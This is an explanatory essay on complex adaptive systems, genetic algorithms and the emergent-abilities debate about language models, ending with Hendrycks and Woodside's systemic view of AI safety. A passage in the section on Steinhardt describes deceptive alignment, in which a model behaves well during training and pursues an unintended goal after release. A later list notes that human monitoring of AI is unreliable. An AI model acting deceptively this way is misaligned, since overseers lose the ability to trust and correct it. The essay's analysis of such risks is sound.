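# Complex Adaptive Systems Thinking Applied to AI Models and the AI Ecosystem

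## What is a complex adaptive system, and where does the idea come from?

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that adjust their behaviour to one another and to their surroundings. An ant colony is the usual example. An ant that finds food lays a trail of scent on its way home. Other ants that cross the trail tend to follow it and, if they find food, add their own scent. Ants on a short route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and draws more ants, until most of the foragers are using the short route even though no ant has compared the routes. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the brain are the other standard examples. Holland (1993), the University of Michigan computer scientist who did most to shape the idea, describes them all as large numbers of diverse agents that "learn as they interact".

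A watch also has many interacting parts, but each gear does the same thing whatever happens to the others. If one is removed, the rest do not rearrange themselves, and the watch stops. A gas has far more parts than a watch or a colony, and its molecules collide all the time, but they never change how they respond to a collision. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, compare a gas with a human body containing the same molecules. A list of every molecule's position and speed would be longer for the gas, because its molecules are in no particular order. At the scale of human perception, though, temperature and pressure determine what the gas does, while the body shows new detail at every scale from limbs down to cells. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones that still predict what the system does is called coarse-graining.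 It works very well for gases, but nobody has found summary variables for colonies or markets that work as well as temperature does for a gas.

A few more terms recur, and the ants illustrate most of them. Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts lack and that an observer can describe without tracking every part, such as the colony's ability to find short routes. Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions without a central plan. A feedback loop is a circle of causes in which a change comes back to strengthen or weaken itself. The scent trail strengthens itself by drawing ants, and evaporation weakens it. Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes, so adding up what each part does alone gives the wrong answer for the whole. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change causes a large shift. For example, a few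 extra foragers can sustain a trail whose scent would otherwise evaporate before the next ant arrived.

Of these, emergence is the hardest to define. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as its only defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Water is wet, for example, but a single water molecule is not. Writers have associated emergence with many other features, including unpredictability, irreducibility and sudden jumps, but McKenzie thinks nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

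### From Anderson's essay to the Santa Fe Institute

The slogan "more is different" comes from the title of a paper by the physicist Philip Anderson. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) accepts reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and notes that most working scientists accept it without question. But the paper denies that reasoning from those laws up to the world works as well as reducing the world to them. It argues that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. Chemistry is therefore more than applied physics, and biology is more than applied chemistry. The argument concerns emergence rather than adaptation, and emergence can occur without adaptation, as in a magnet, which has properties that no single atom in it has even though its atoms do not learn.

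The research programme came from senior scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, whom the chemist George Cowan began gathering for weekly discussions in 1982. They wanted an institute without departments, for problems that fell between the established disciplines. According to German's *Conception to birth*, a history drawn largely from the founders' recollections, they incorporated it in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute because a treatment centre for alcoholics already owned the name they preferred, "Santa Fe Institute". Cowan later bought the name from the centre for $5,000. Two founding workshops in autumn 1984 drew about 60 people, including Anderson. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann had hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the institute's 1985 budget was $83,000.

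The founders chose people first, and a common subject emerged later. Gell-Mann, in *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, recalled how the meetings turned their attention to simplicity, complexity and "what we came to call complex adaptive systems". By 1992 this was the institute's shared theme. Anderson (1992), in *Complexity II*, listed what it covered: biological populations, economies, organisms, the immune system, and John Holland's adaptive computer programs. He added that the institute consciously used the theme to keep its different parts in intellectual contact, which a shared vocabulary can do well with or without a shared theory.

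### What Holland added

Holland's contribution was to make the parts themselves adaptive. An adaptive agent changes its own rules of behaviour in the light of results. A single ant is a marginal case by this standard, because most of its rules came from natural selection over many generations. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) lists four features of such systems. Many agents send and receive signals at once. Their actions are conditional, of the form IF this signal is present THEN do that. Groups of rules combine into reusable modules. The agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance. Such a system rarely settles down, so the mathematics of equilibrium is of limited use in studying it. Holland considered a system in stable equilibrium essentially dead, according to Forrest and Mitchell (2016), two of his long-standing collaborators.

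An agent that revises its rules must solve two problems. It must find new rules worth trying, which Holland calls rule discovery. It must also work out which of its existing rules contributed to a success that came much later, as a chess player who wins on move forty must work out which earlier moves helped. For rule discovery, Holland had the genetic algorithm, a technique from the 1960s that breeds new solutions from the better existing ones.

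The standard classroom exercise asks for the five-bit string whose value, read as a binary number, has the largest square. The answer is plainly 11111, or 31, which scores 961, but the algorithm has nothing to go on except the scores of the strings it tries. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, from a high school in Virginia, starts with four random strings:

| String | Value | Score (value squared) | Share of total score | Copies in mating pool |
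|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1 |

The program first selects parents by spinning a roulette wheel four times, with each string's slice proportional to its score. In this run, the weakest string drops out and the strongest is selected twice. In crossover, two parents then swap all the bits after a chosen point. In TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, 01101 and 11000 cross after the fourth bit to produce 01100 and 11001, which score 144 and 625. The other copy of 11000 crosses with 10011 after the second bit. This produces 10000, which scores 256, and 11011 (27 in decimal), which combines the first two bits of 11000 with the last three of 10011 and scores 729. In one generation, the average score rises from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best score from 576 to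 729.

The last step is mutation, which occasionally flips a bit at random. Holland (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms*, an article for *Scientific American*, puts the rate at roughly one symbol in 10,000 and regards mutation mainly as insurance against a population that has become too uniform to evolve. In the exercise, 11011 needs a 1 in the third place to become the perfect 11111, and the only string in the new generation that has one is 01100, the worst of the four. If that string leaves no offspring, crossover can't bring the 1 back, and the population has to rely on mutation.

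Holland also had a theory of why the method works. Every string belongs to many families at once. The string 11000 belongs to 32, including 1\*\*\*\* (all strings that begin with 1), 11\*\*\* and \*\*000. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about all of its families, which Holland called implicit parallelism. Selection then multiplies each family roughly in proportion to its average score. In the exercise, the two strings in 1\*\*\*\* average 468.5, against 292.5 for the whole population, so the family should grow from two members to about 3.2, and it grows to three. According to the building-block hypothesis, short patterns that score well survive crossover, because the cut seldom falls inside them, and combine into longer patterns that score better still.

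Holland describes one practical success of genetic algorithms, on a jet-turbine design problem with at least 100 variables. An engineer working alone took about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. An engineer using an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, got twice the improvement in under a day but then could get no further. A genetic algorithm seeded with the expert system's designs reached three times the improvement in two days. This is good evidence that the method can be useful in combination with others, but it does not test the explanation of why it works.

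### Rules that bid against each other

To address the problem of credit, Holland developed a second invention, the classifier system. This is an agent made up of a population of IF/THEN rules, written as strings in which the sign # means "don't care". In Holland's example, a frog has a general rule to flee from anything that moves. Under a more specific rule, it pursues things that are moving, airborne, small and near. Under a third, still more specific rule, it leaves such a thing alone if it is striped. When several rules match, the most specific one governs, so the general rule remains the default for unfamiliar cases.

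In the later, more general version, the rules compete in a kind of market. Each rule has a strength, which Holland treats as cash in hand. When a rule's conditions are met, it bids in proportion to its strength. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rule whose signal triggered it. A rule that produces a useful result also receives a reward from outside the system. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets to a fire.

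In an example with two linked rules, rule A makes the frog creep towards a distant fly and posts a signal, and rule B responds to that signal by making the frog strike. Both rules start with a strength of 200 and bid a tenth of it, figures taken from Jacob's lecture slides, *Classifier Systems*. A caught fly is worth 100.

- On the first hunt A bids 20, which goes to the environment, since no rule triggered A. B bids 20 and pays it to A. B then collects the 100. A is back at 200 and B stands at 280.
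- On the second hunt A pays out 20 again, but B now bids 28. A ends at 208 and B at 352.
- On the third, A ends at 222.4 and B at 416.8.

Rule A has never received a reward directly, but it is getting stronger because it sets up a rule that does. If the hunts keep succeeding, both strengths level off at 1,000, where each rule gives up 100 and receives 100 each time. If the flies disappear, B stops recovering its bids and weakens, and then A weakens too. No rule has to store the whole sequence, because every transfer of strength is local. Meanwhile, a genetic algorithm breeds the strong rules and replaces the weak ones with their offspring.

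Forrest and Mitchell credit this scheme with anticipating much of modern reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. But its performance depends on the details of its accounting. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a lecture for economists, simulates a system with two rules that choose between slot machines paying 3 and 1 on average. When the chance of choosing a rule is proportional to its strength, the system plays the better machine 75 per cent of the time and never learns to play it every time. Holland and several colleagues at Santa Fe, including the economist Brian Arthur, nevertheless used classifier systems as simulated traders in a market that produced bubbles and crashes.

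### The Royal Road

In the early 1990s, Holland helped test whether genetic algorithms succeeded for the reason he had given. He worked with Stephanie Forrest and with Melanie Mitchell, who later studied what language models understand. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, they tried to identify the features that make a problem suitable for the method, then built problems that had those features and little else.

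The simplest uses a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s scores 8 points and any other block scores nothing, so a string of all 1s scores 64. The function is designed to contain building blocks. If the hypothesis is right, the genetic algorithm should find each block somewhere in its population and combine them, while a hill-climber, which changes a single string one bit at a time, should struggle.

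In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compare a genetic algorithm with three hill-climbers on a problem designed to suit the genetic algorithm, running each method 200 times. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. Two hill-climbers that moved only when the score improved never found it within 256,000 evaluations. The third, which is even simpler, flips a random bit and keeps the result unless the score falls. It needed 6,179 evaluations on average, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

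Most single flips leave the score unchanged, and the winning climber accepted those flips, so it could wander across the flat stretches where the other two climbers got stuck. The genetic algorithm was hampered by what the experimenters call hitchhiking. Once a string completes a block, its descendants take over the population and carry along any 0s from elsewhere in that string. The 1s needed for other blocks die out before they can be used. Implicit parallelism assumes that the population keeps sampling every block independently, but this stops after an early success.

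Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm would be if it recognised and saved every good block as soon as it appeared. For *N* blocks of *K* bits, the drifting hill-climber needs about 2^*K* × *N* × (log *N* + 0.58) evaluations. The ideal algorithm needs about 2^*K* × (log *N* + 0.58), which is *N* times fewer, or roughly 700 evaluations for eight blocks of eight bits. Holland's mechanism would therefore be very fast if it operated cleanly, but in the actual algorithm it did not. The group then tried a 128-bit problem on which each advance raised the score only slightly, so that no early winner could take over the population. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill-climber, and reached the third about twice as often, though neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

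Mitchell and Forrest conclude in *Fitness Landscapes* that "it is not enough to invoke the Building-Block Hypothesis" to say which problems suit the method. The trouble was not confined to toy problems. In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg tested two tasks from the existing literature, including a factory-scheduling problem, and found that simple hill-climbing did as well as the genetic algorithms designed for them, or better. The hypothesis still described something that can happen under the right balance of population size, selection and mutation, but as a general account of why evolution-like search works, it had failed the first precise test that its own author helped to set. The field deserves credit for turning an appealing idea into a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and for learning from the failure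 what the idea had left out.

Evolutionary search has since returned in another form in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), where language models propose mutations as edits to working computer code. This removes an obstacle Holland described in 1992, which is that random changes to the text of an ordinary program usually don't produce a valid program.

### A field without a definition of complexity

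Complexity scientists have no agreed definition of complexity. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define it as the length of a description, so a system with *N* possible behaviours has complexity log₂ *N*, and a light bulb that is either on or off has a complexity of one bit. This number depends on the scale of the description and on which behaviours the observer counts. In *The Complex World*, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, instead describes complexity by contrast, with closed, reversible, predictable systems at one end and open, self-organising, adaptive ones at the other. In an interview for Brain Inspired's *How To Think Like a Complexity Scientist* (2025), he spoke at length about how hard it is to define his field.

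The term "complex adaptive system" has no settled definition. Holland himself changed his list of essential features. Smith and Bedau (2000) count seven in his 1995 book *Hidden Order*, while his 2006 list has four. Forrest and Mitchell list properties that most people in the field now accept, such as nonlinear interactions, emergent behaviour, structure at several scales and rules that keep adapting, but they call the list "far from a formal characterization".

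Holland was not worried by the lack of a sharp definition, pointing out that biology has advanced rapidly without one for "life" or "species". The comparison is only partly fair, because biologists seldom disagree about whether a given thing is alive, and they have theories from which they can work out what to expect of it if it is. Calling something a complex adaptive system gives us far less idea of what to expect. Many of Holland's models were exploratory in any case, meaning that they show how a pattern could arise but do not forecast when or where it will.

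Holland claimed in 2006 that every carefully studied complex adaptive system has lever points, places where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine has on the immune system. He also wrote that there was no theory for finding them, a gap that matters most to people who want to intervene in these systems.

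## Are the abilities of large language models emergent, and do they amount to intelligence?

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt borrowed Anderson's title for a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He claims that increasing the scale of machine-learning systems changes them in kind. These systems include large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The opening post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, gives four cases. By about 1995, storage was cheap enough for programs to learn from large collections of data. By about 2015, faster hardware had made very deep networks practical. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to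 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In 2021, researchers described "grokking" in small networks. After 1,000 training steps, the networks fitted their training examples perfectly but failed almost every new example. At around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise.

Most machine-learning researchers forecast by extending trends. Steinhardt thinks this method undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He therefore gives more weight to thought experiments about failures that no existing system shows. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* he works through deceptive alignment, in which a model with a goal its developers did not intend behaves well during training and pursues that goal after release. He says he is sceptical of such stories at first, but less so after reflecting on emergent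 behaviour.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because today's models don't show it, but it doesn't make any particular failure likely. One reader commented that the post shows at most that sharp changes are hard to predict, and Steinhardt replied that he wanted a more even mix of data and philosophy, not to favor philosophy over data. Four cases are also weak evidence of a trend. Steinhardt admits that selection and recency may bias his list, and the two oldest cases concern what researchers were able to try, not a change within any one system. The post's emphasis on sharp changes is also in tension with the last thesis of the series, that well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about future ones.

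### Are the jumps real?

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues published the field's usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. The paper lists 137 such abilities. In the much-cited example of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion gets 80 per cent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), credits these figures to Ganguli and colleagues (2022), who contrasted them with the smooth fall in the models' overall prediction error.

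Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that strict scoring creates the apparent jumps in ability. For example, a sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets an *L*-digit answer right with probability *p*^*L*.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Chance of getting all ten right |
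|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

When a model's accuracy per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its score for getting all five digits right rises by 0.14. When accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.9, that score rises by 0.42. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of twenty five-digit answers, a model that gets half its digits right will more often than not score zero and seem to have no ability at all. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, and separately used larger tests, and reported smooth curves both times. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing harsh enough measures.

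Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They object that partial credit is a strange way to mark arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that scores on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, jump even with partial credit. They also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for counting a task as emergent only if the whole range of scores is more than 100 times the median step between models. In their example, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent look like a jump but give a ratio of only 8.5. However, this example also fails the looser threshold of 20 that Berti and colleagues suggest, which weakens their point.

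Newer experiments go beyond this argument about marking. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. They found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the prediction error, a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes on counting and addition, varying the random seed. Near the threshold, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. They saw the same split when they partly retrained two small language models 80 times.

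Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in leaderboard data covering thousands of models. This is compatible with sudden jumps in individual models, because pooling many models gives a smooth average if the odds of success rise smoothly. Schaeffer's arithmetic explains many of the reported jumps, but some are real. Even if the odds change smoothly, a company that trains one very large model gets only one draw, so its result remains uncertain.

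### Emergence as a simpler description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a few coarse-grained variables explain what it does. Those variables must "screen off" the details below them, as temperature and pressure do for a gas, so that the behaviour can be predicted without looking at individual weights. The change from the detailed description to the coarse-grained one need not be sudden, and a sudden jump in the performance curve is not enough to show emergence. A computer program that lacks its last control loop, for example, may do nothing useful until the programmer adds it, but nobody would call the improvement emergent.

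They apply the term when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly at a threshold, as water does when it freezes, and its new state has a new description.
- **Compression.** The system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
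- **Novel bases.** The system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities.
- **Generalisation.** What the system learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

The evidence Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence depends on where a system's structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as ant colonies, brains and language models, evolution or learning has drawn structure from a complex environment and adjusted the parts one by one. These systems can still show emergence, and ants' scent trails are one of the paper's examples. But a skill that the training data more or less programmed into a network is a poor candidate, so good test results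 alone can't show that an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also distrust comparisons with freezing water, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters and a vast amount of text.

Krakauer and colleagues' most interesting test case is a network that plays the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the network only on sequences of legal moves and found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. This looks like compression, since a board summarises the many move sequences that lead to it. Krakauer and colleagues still do not call it emergent. They cite later work that describes the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the encoded board to choose moves. The second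 objection seems too harsh, because when Li and colleagues altered the encoded board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The first is harder to answer, because a large collection of special-purpose rules would not be a compressed description of the game.

Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and turn it into three questions that experiments can answer: whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit makes the individual weights unnecessary for prediction. Researchers have begun to collect this evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on the 2022 list remain untested. Complexity science has contributed a usable programme of experiments, but it helps less with Steinhardt's question. A dangerous ability is just as dangerous without a compact description, although finding such a description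 would give engineers something to monitor and adjust.

### Capability, understanding and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, because it can't draw an analogy between two of its functions or turn one into something new. A physicist who understands the inverse square law for gravity can apply it to electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving many problems quickly and with little effort, using a few concepts that are easy to modify and pass on. They summarize this as "less is more", and see language models as doing more with more.

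Krakauer and colleagues support this with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which arbitrary symbols pair together in different contexts, and a characteristic pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A person who is told the rule in a sentence can form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown this in a language model. Models do follow new instructions at once, so the test would have to be whether an instruction reorganises their internal representations in a comparable way.

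Two of the three, Mitchell and Krakauer, had already written about understanding in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, of whom 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. They warn that models can score well by using shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer do not conclude that machines can't understand, but suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, with statistical models best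 where a task needs enormous amounts of stored knowledge.

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested the point about shortcuts on newer models in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. They also asked for the rule in words. When the grids were written out as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. When the grids were shown as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' capacity for abstraction with text and understated it with images.

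Mitchell's position shifted a little in 2026. In March she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty requires world models and analogy, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet. In June, her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* collected cases where models fail on easy variants of problems they can solve. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size is irrelevant and the total is 190, but details like this made several models do much worse. By July an AI system had solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question in geometry, by joining two areas of mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell called this creative. But it reminded her of EURISKO, a program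 that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a human to pick out the few good ones, and she wanted to know how many wrong paths the newer system had tried.

### The proofs of late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find approximate answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing data with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors, and the new one differs from the "long code" and "short code" that she names for comparison. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis,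 a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The claim that language models can't deal with novelty is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. The models had surely read most of the published work on unique games, but that work did not contain the new code. The comparison with EURISKO also fits less well than it did in July, because the Unique Games proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so nobody had to pick it out of worthless output by eye. The proofs also weaken the contrast that Krakauer and colleagues draw between a mathematician, who makes analogies, and a vast collection of calculators. Krakauer and colleagues had expected models to outdo people at many tasks, but mainly by brute force.

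The proofs do little to answer Mitchell's complaint about inconsistency. A mathematical problem needs only one correct proof, and Lean can reject any number of failed attempts, but someone who relies on a model for everyday sums needs it to be right every time. That standard is fair, since a person who can do a sum can usually do it again. But requiring a perfect run is also the kind of harsh scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right 86 per cent of the time. To show that a model lacks a concept, rather than slips occasionally, its errors would have to cluster on particular questions. The kiwi problems come closer to such a test because the errors followed one kind of change in the wording, but the models that failed them date from 2025 or earlier.

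None of this shows whether the abilities are emergent in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, because a proof is an output and their criterion concerns what happens inside the network. The evidence on "less is more" is also mixed so far. The Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines within a week. Human mathematicians shorten their first proofs too, so the original length is weak evidence about intelligence. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, so the paper did not convey its ideas simply. But when she asked a model what one part of the construction achieved, it pieced the answer together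 from claims scattered through the paper.

To judge how much work it took to find a proof, one would need to know the computation behind each success, including the failed attempts, and have some sign of whether the new ideas are reusable. The proof's length and readability don't measure that work. If mathematicians or models start using the new code to prove other theorems, that would be strong evidence of the economy that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind.

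## Why do Hendrycks and Woodside favour indirect interventions, and does the argument hold?

Holland believed that every complex adaptive system has lever points, but he had no theory for finding them. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed where to look for them in AI. They wrote the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* for researchers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Many of these researchers judge a project by how it would directly reduce the risk, and Hendrycks and Woodside think they therefore miss causes that work indirectly. For example, rising national wealth reduces child deaths, even though nobody can credit it with saving a particular child.

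Hendrycks and Woodside argue that neural networks, the laboratories that train them and the societies that use them are all complex systems. Nobody can foresee every failure of such a system by studying its design, and the system often adjusts in ways that undo a direct fix. They therefore favour working on systemic factors, which are background conditions, such as competitive pressure and safety culture, that make many different accidents more or less likely. Since many factors matter at once, they think the field should spread its effort across them.

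Hendrycks and Woodside admit that the comparison with child deaths is imperfect. Statisticians have plenty of data to establish how wealth affects child deaths, but humanity would not survive to collect data on existential catastrophes. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore rely on factors that have mattered in other dangerous industries.

### Seven hallmarks and five lessons

Hendrycks later expanded the argument in *Complex Systems*, a chapter of his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He lists seven hallmarks of complexity and finds each of them in neural networks:

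| Hallmark | Example in neural networks |
|---|---|
| Emergence | Larger language models can do three-digit arithmetic |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | A little noise makes a network misclassify a picture of a cat |
| Self-organisation | Training shapes the network without a plan for what each part will do |
| Self-organised criticality | Grokking, the sudden late improvement on new examples |
| Distributed functionality | Many neurons respond to any one feature |
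| Scalable structure | Prediction error follows a power law |
| Adaptive behaviour | A model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt |

Some of these matches are loose. Self-organised criticality means that a system keeps itself near a tipping point, as a sandpile does while grains fall on it. A network that groks crosses a threshold once, because researchers kept training it. The power law is even evidence against unpredictability, because engineers can fit it to small models and use it to forecast the average error of a large one. Hendrycks gives the error as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data and *E* the error that no model can remove. Laboratories and governments fit the hallmarks more easily, since they consist of people who respond to one another.

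Hendrycks draws five lessons for AI safety:

1. Theory can't reveal every way a complex system will fail, so safety will take some trial and error.
2. Subgoals can displace the goal they were meant to serve. A politician who pursues jobs in order to improve residents' lives may end up approving a factory that poisons them.
3. A system that is safe when small may not be safe when it is larger.
4. Complex systems that work have usually grown out of simpler ones that worked, so developers should make small systems safe and scale them up cautiously.
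5. Any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable, so having a person monitor an AI system does not guarantee safety.

Most of these lessons come from *The Systems Bible*, John Gall's half-humorous book from the 1970s about why systems go wrong. Hendrycks and Woodside regard complex systems theory as predictive, partly because Gall's maxim that goals within a system come first anticipated the later worry that training might produce an AI model with a goal of its own. The maxim does describe this failure in advance, but it can't be used to predict which models will fail this way or how often. In the textbook, Hendrycks makes the more modest claim that the complex systems paradigm "does give us a vocabulary for thinking about them".

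Hendrycks also calls AI safety a wicked problem, meaning one with no agreed definition, no final solution and no way to test an answer except by trying it. A mechanic can tell when a car is fixed, but we may never be able to declare AI safe. This description is plausible for the field as a whole, though many tasks within it have clear tests. Hendrycks adds that every wicked problem is unique, so a remedy that works in one system may fail in another. This also limits how much AI researchers can learn from ant colonies and traffic.

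### When systems push back

Hendrycks's best example of a failed direct fix is Mexico City's 1989 driving ban, which barred each car from the roads on certain days according to the last number on its licence plate. Emissions fell at first but then rose above their original level, because people bought extra cars, often old and dirty ones, to drive on more days. In the Netherlands, a 1970s protest movement over children killed by cars persuaded politicians to build cycling infrastructure. A 2018 report found that people there made about 27 per cent of their trips by bike. Hendrycks compares the ban to kicking a ball up the side of a valley, where it rolls back down, and the cycle paths to moving the valley.

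The extra cars are documented, but Hendrycks calls his account of stable states and "restoring forces" largely speculative. Anyone can say after a policy fails that a restoring force counteracted it, but predicting the failure would require identifying the stable state beforehand. The Dutch case is also weak evidence, because the Netherlands is flat, as Hendrycks notes, and had no lasting driving ban like Mexico City's for comparison.

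Some of the other failures hardly need a theory of complexity to explain them. In 2012 Northern Ireland subsidised wood-pellet heating at slightly more than the pellets cost, and people reportedly heated empty buildings for profit. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, on the textbook's website, adds Argentina's bachelor tax of around 1900, which exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down, so bachelors paid women to say they had. An official could have predicted both results by asking what the rule rewarded, and could have fixed them directly by changing the rule.

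Hendrycks's success stories are also hard to reconcile with his advice. The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox by vaccinating people and containing outbreaks, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the compounds that were destroying the ozone layer. Both campaigns attacked a specific cause, and the second did so by prohibition, as Mexico City had. Hendrycks stresses that they took years of effort and worldwide coordination, but this supports persistence more than indirect methods. The target's capacity to adapt is a better explanation of why some direct interventions fail and others succeed. Smallpox never escaped its vaccine, whereas influenza viruses evolve to evade vaccines and drivers can buy second cars.

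### Systemic factors and "systemic safety"

Industrial accidents provide better support for working on systemic factors. In 1984 water entered the pipes of a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Managers had neglected the safety systems and staff training, so even if workers had not let the water in, a different mistake could easily have led to the same disaster. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives competitive pressure as a cause of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had taken shortcuts to keep pace with its rivals.

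The same paper made "systemic safety" a category of research, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. The category covers the use of machine learning to reduce hazards where AI is used, which is narrower than the work on competition and safety culture that the name suggests. One example is cyber defence, in which AI detects intruders and repairs flawed code. This is relevant to AI safety because an attacker who controls the surrounding software may control the AI too. The other example is better decision-making, in which AI forecasts events and raises considerations that leaders have missed, especially in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues consider policy work essential but leave it aside because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers.

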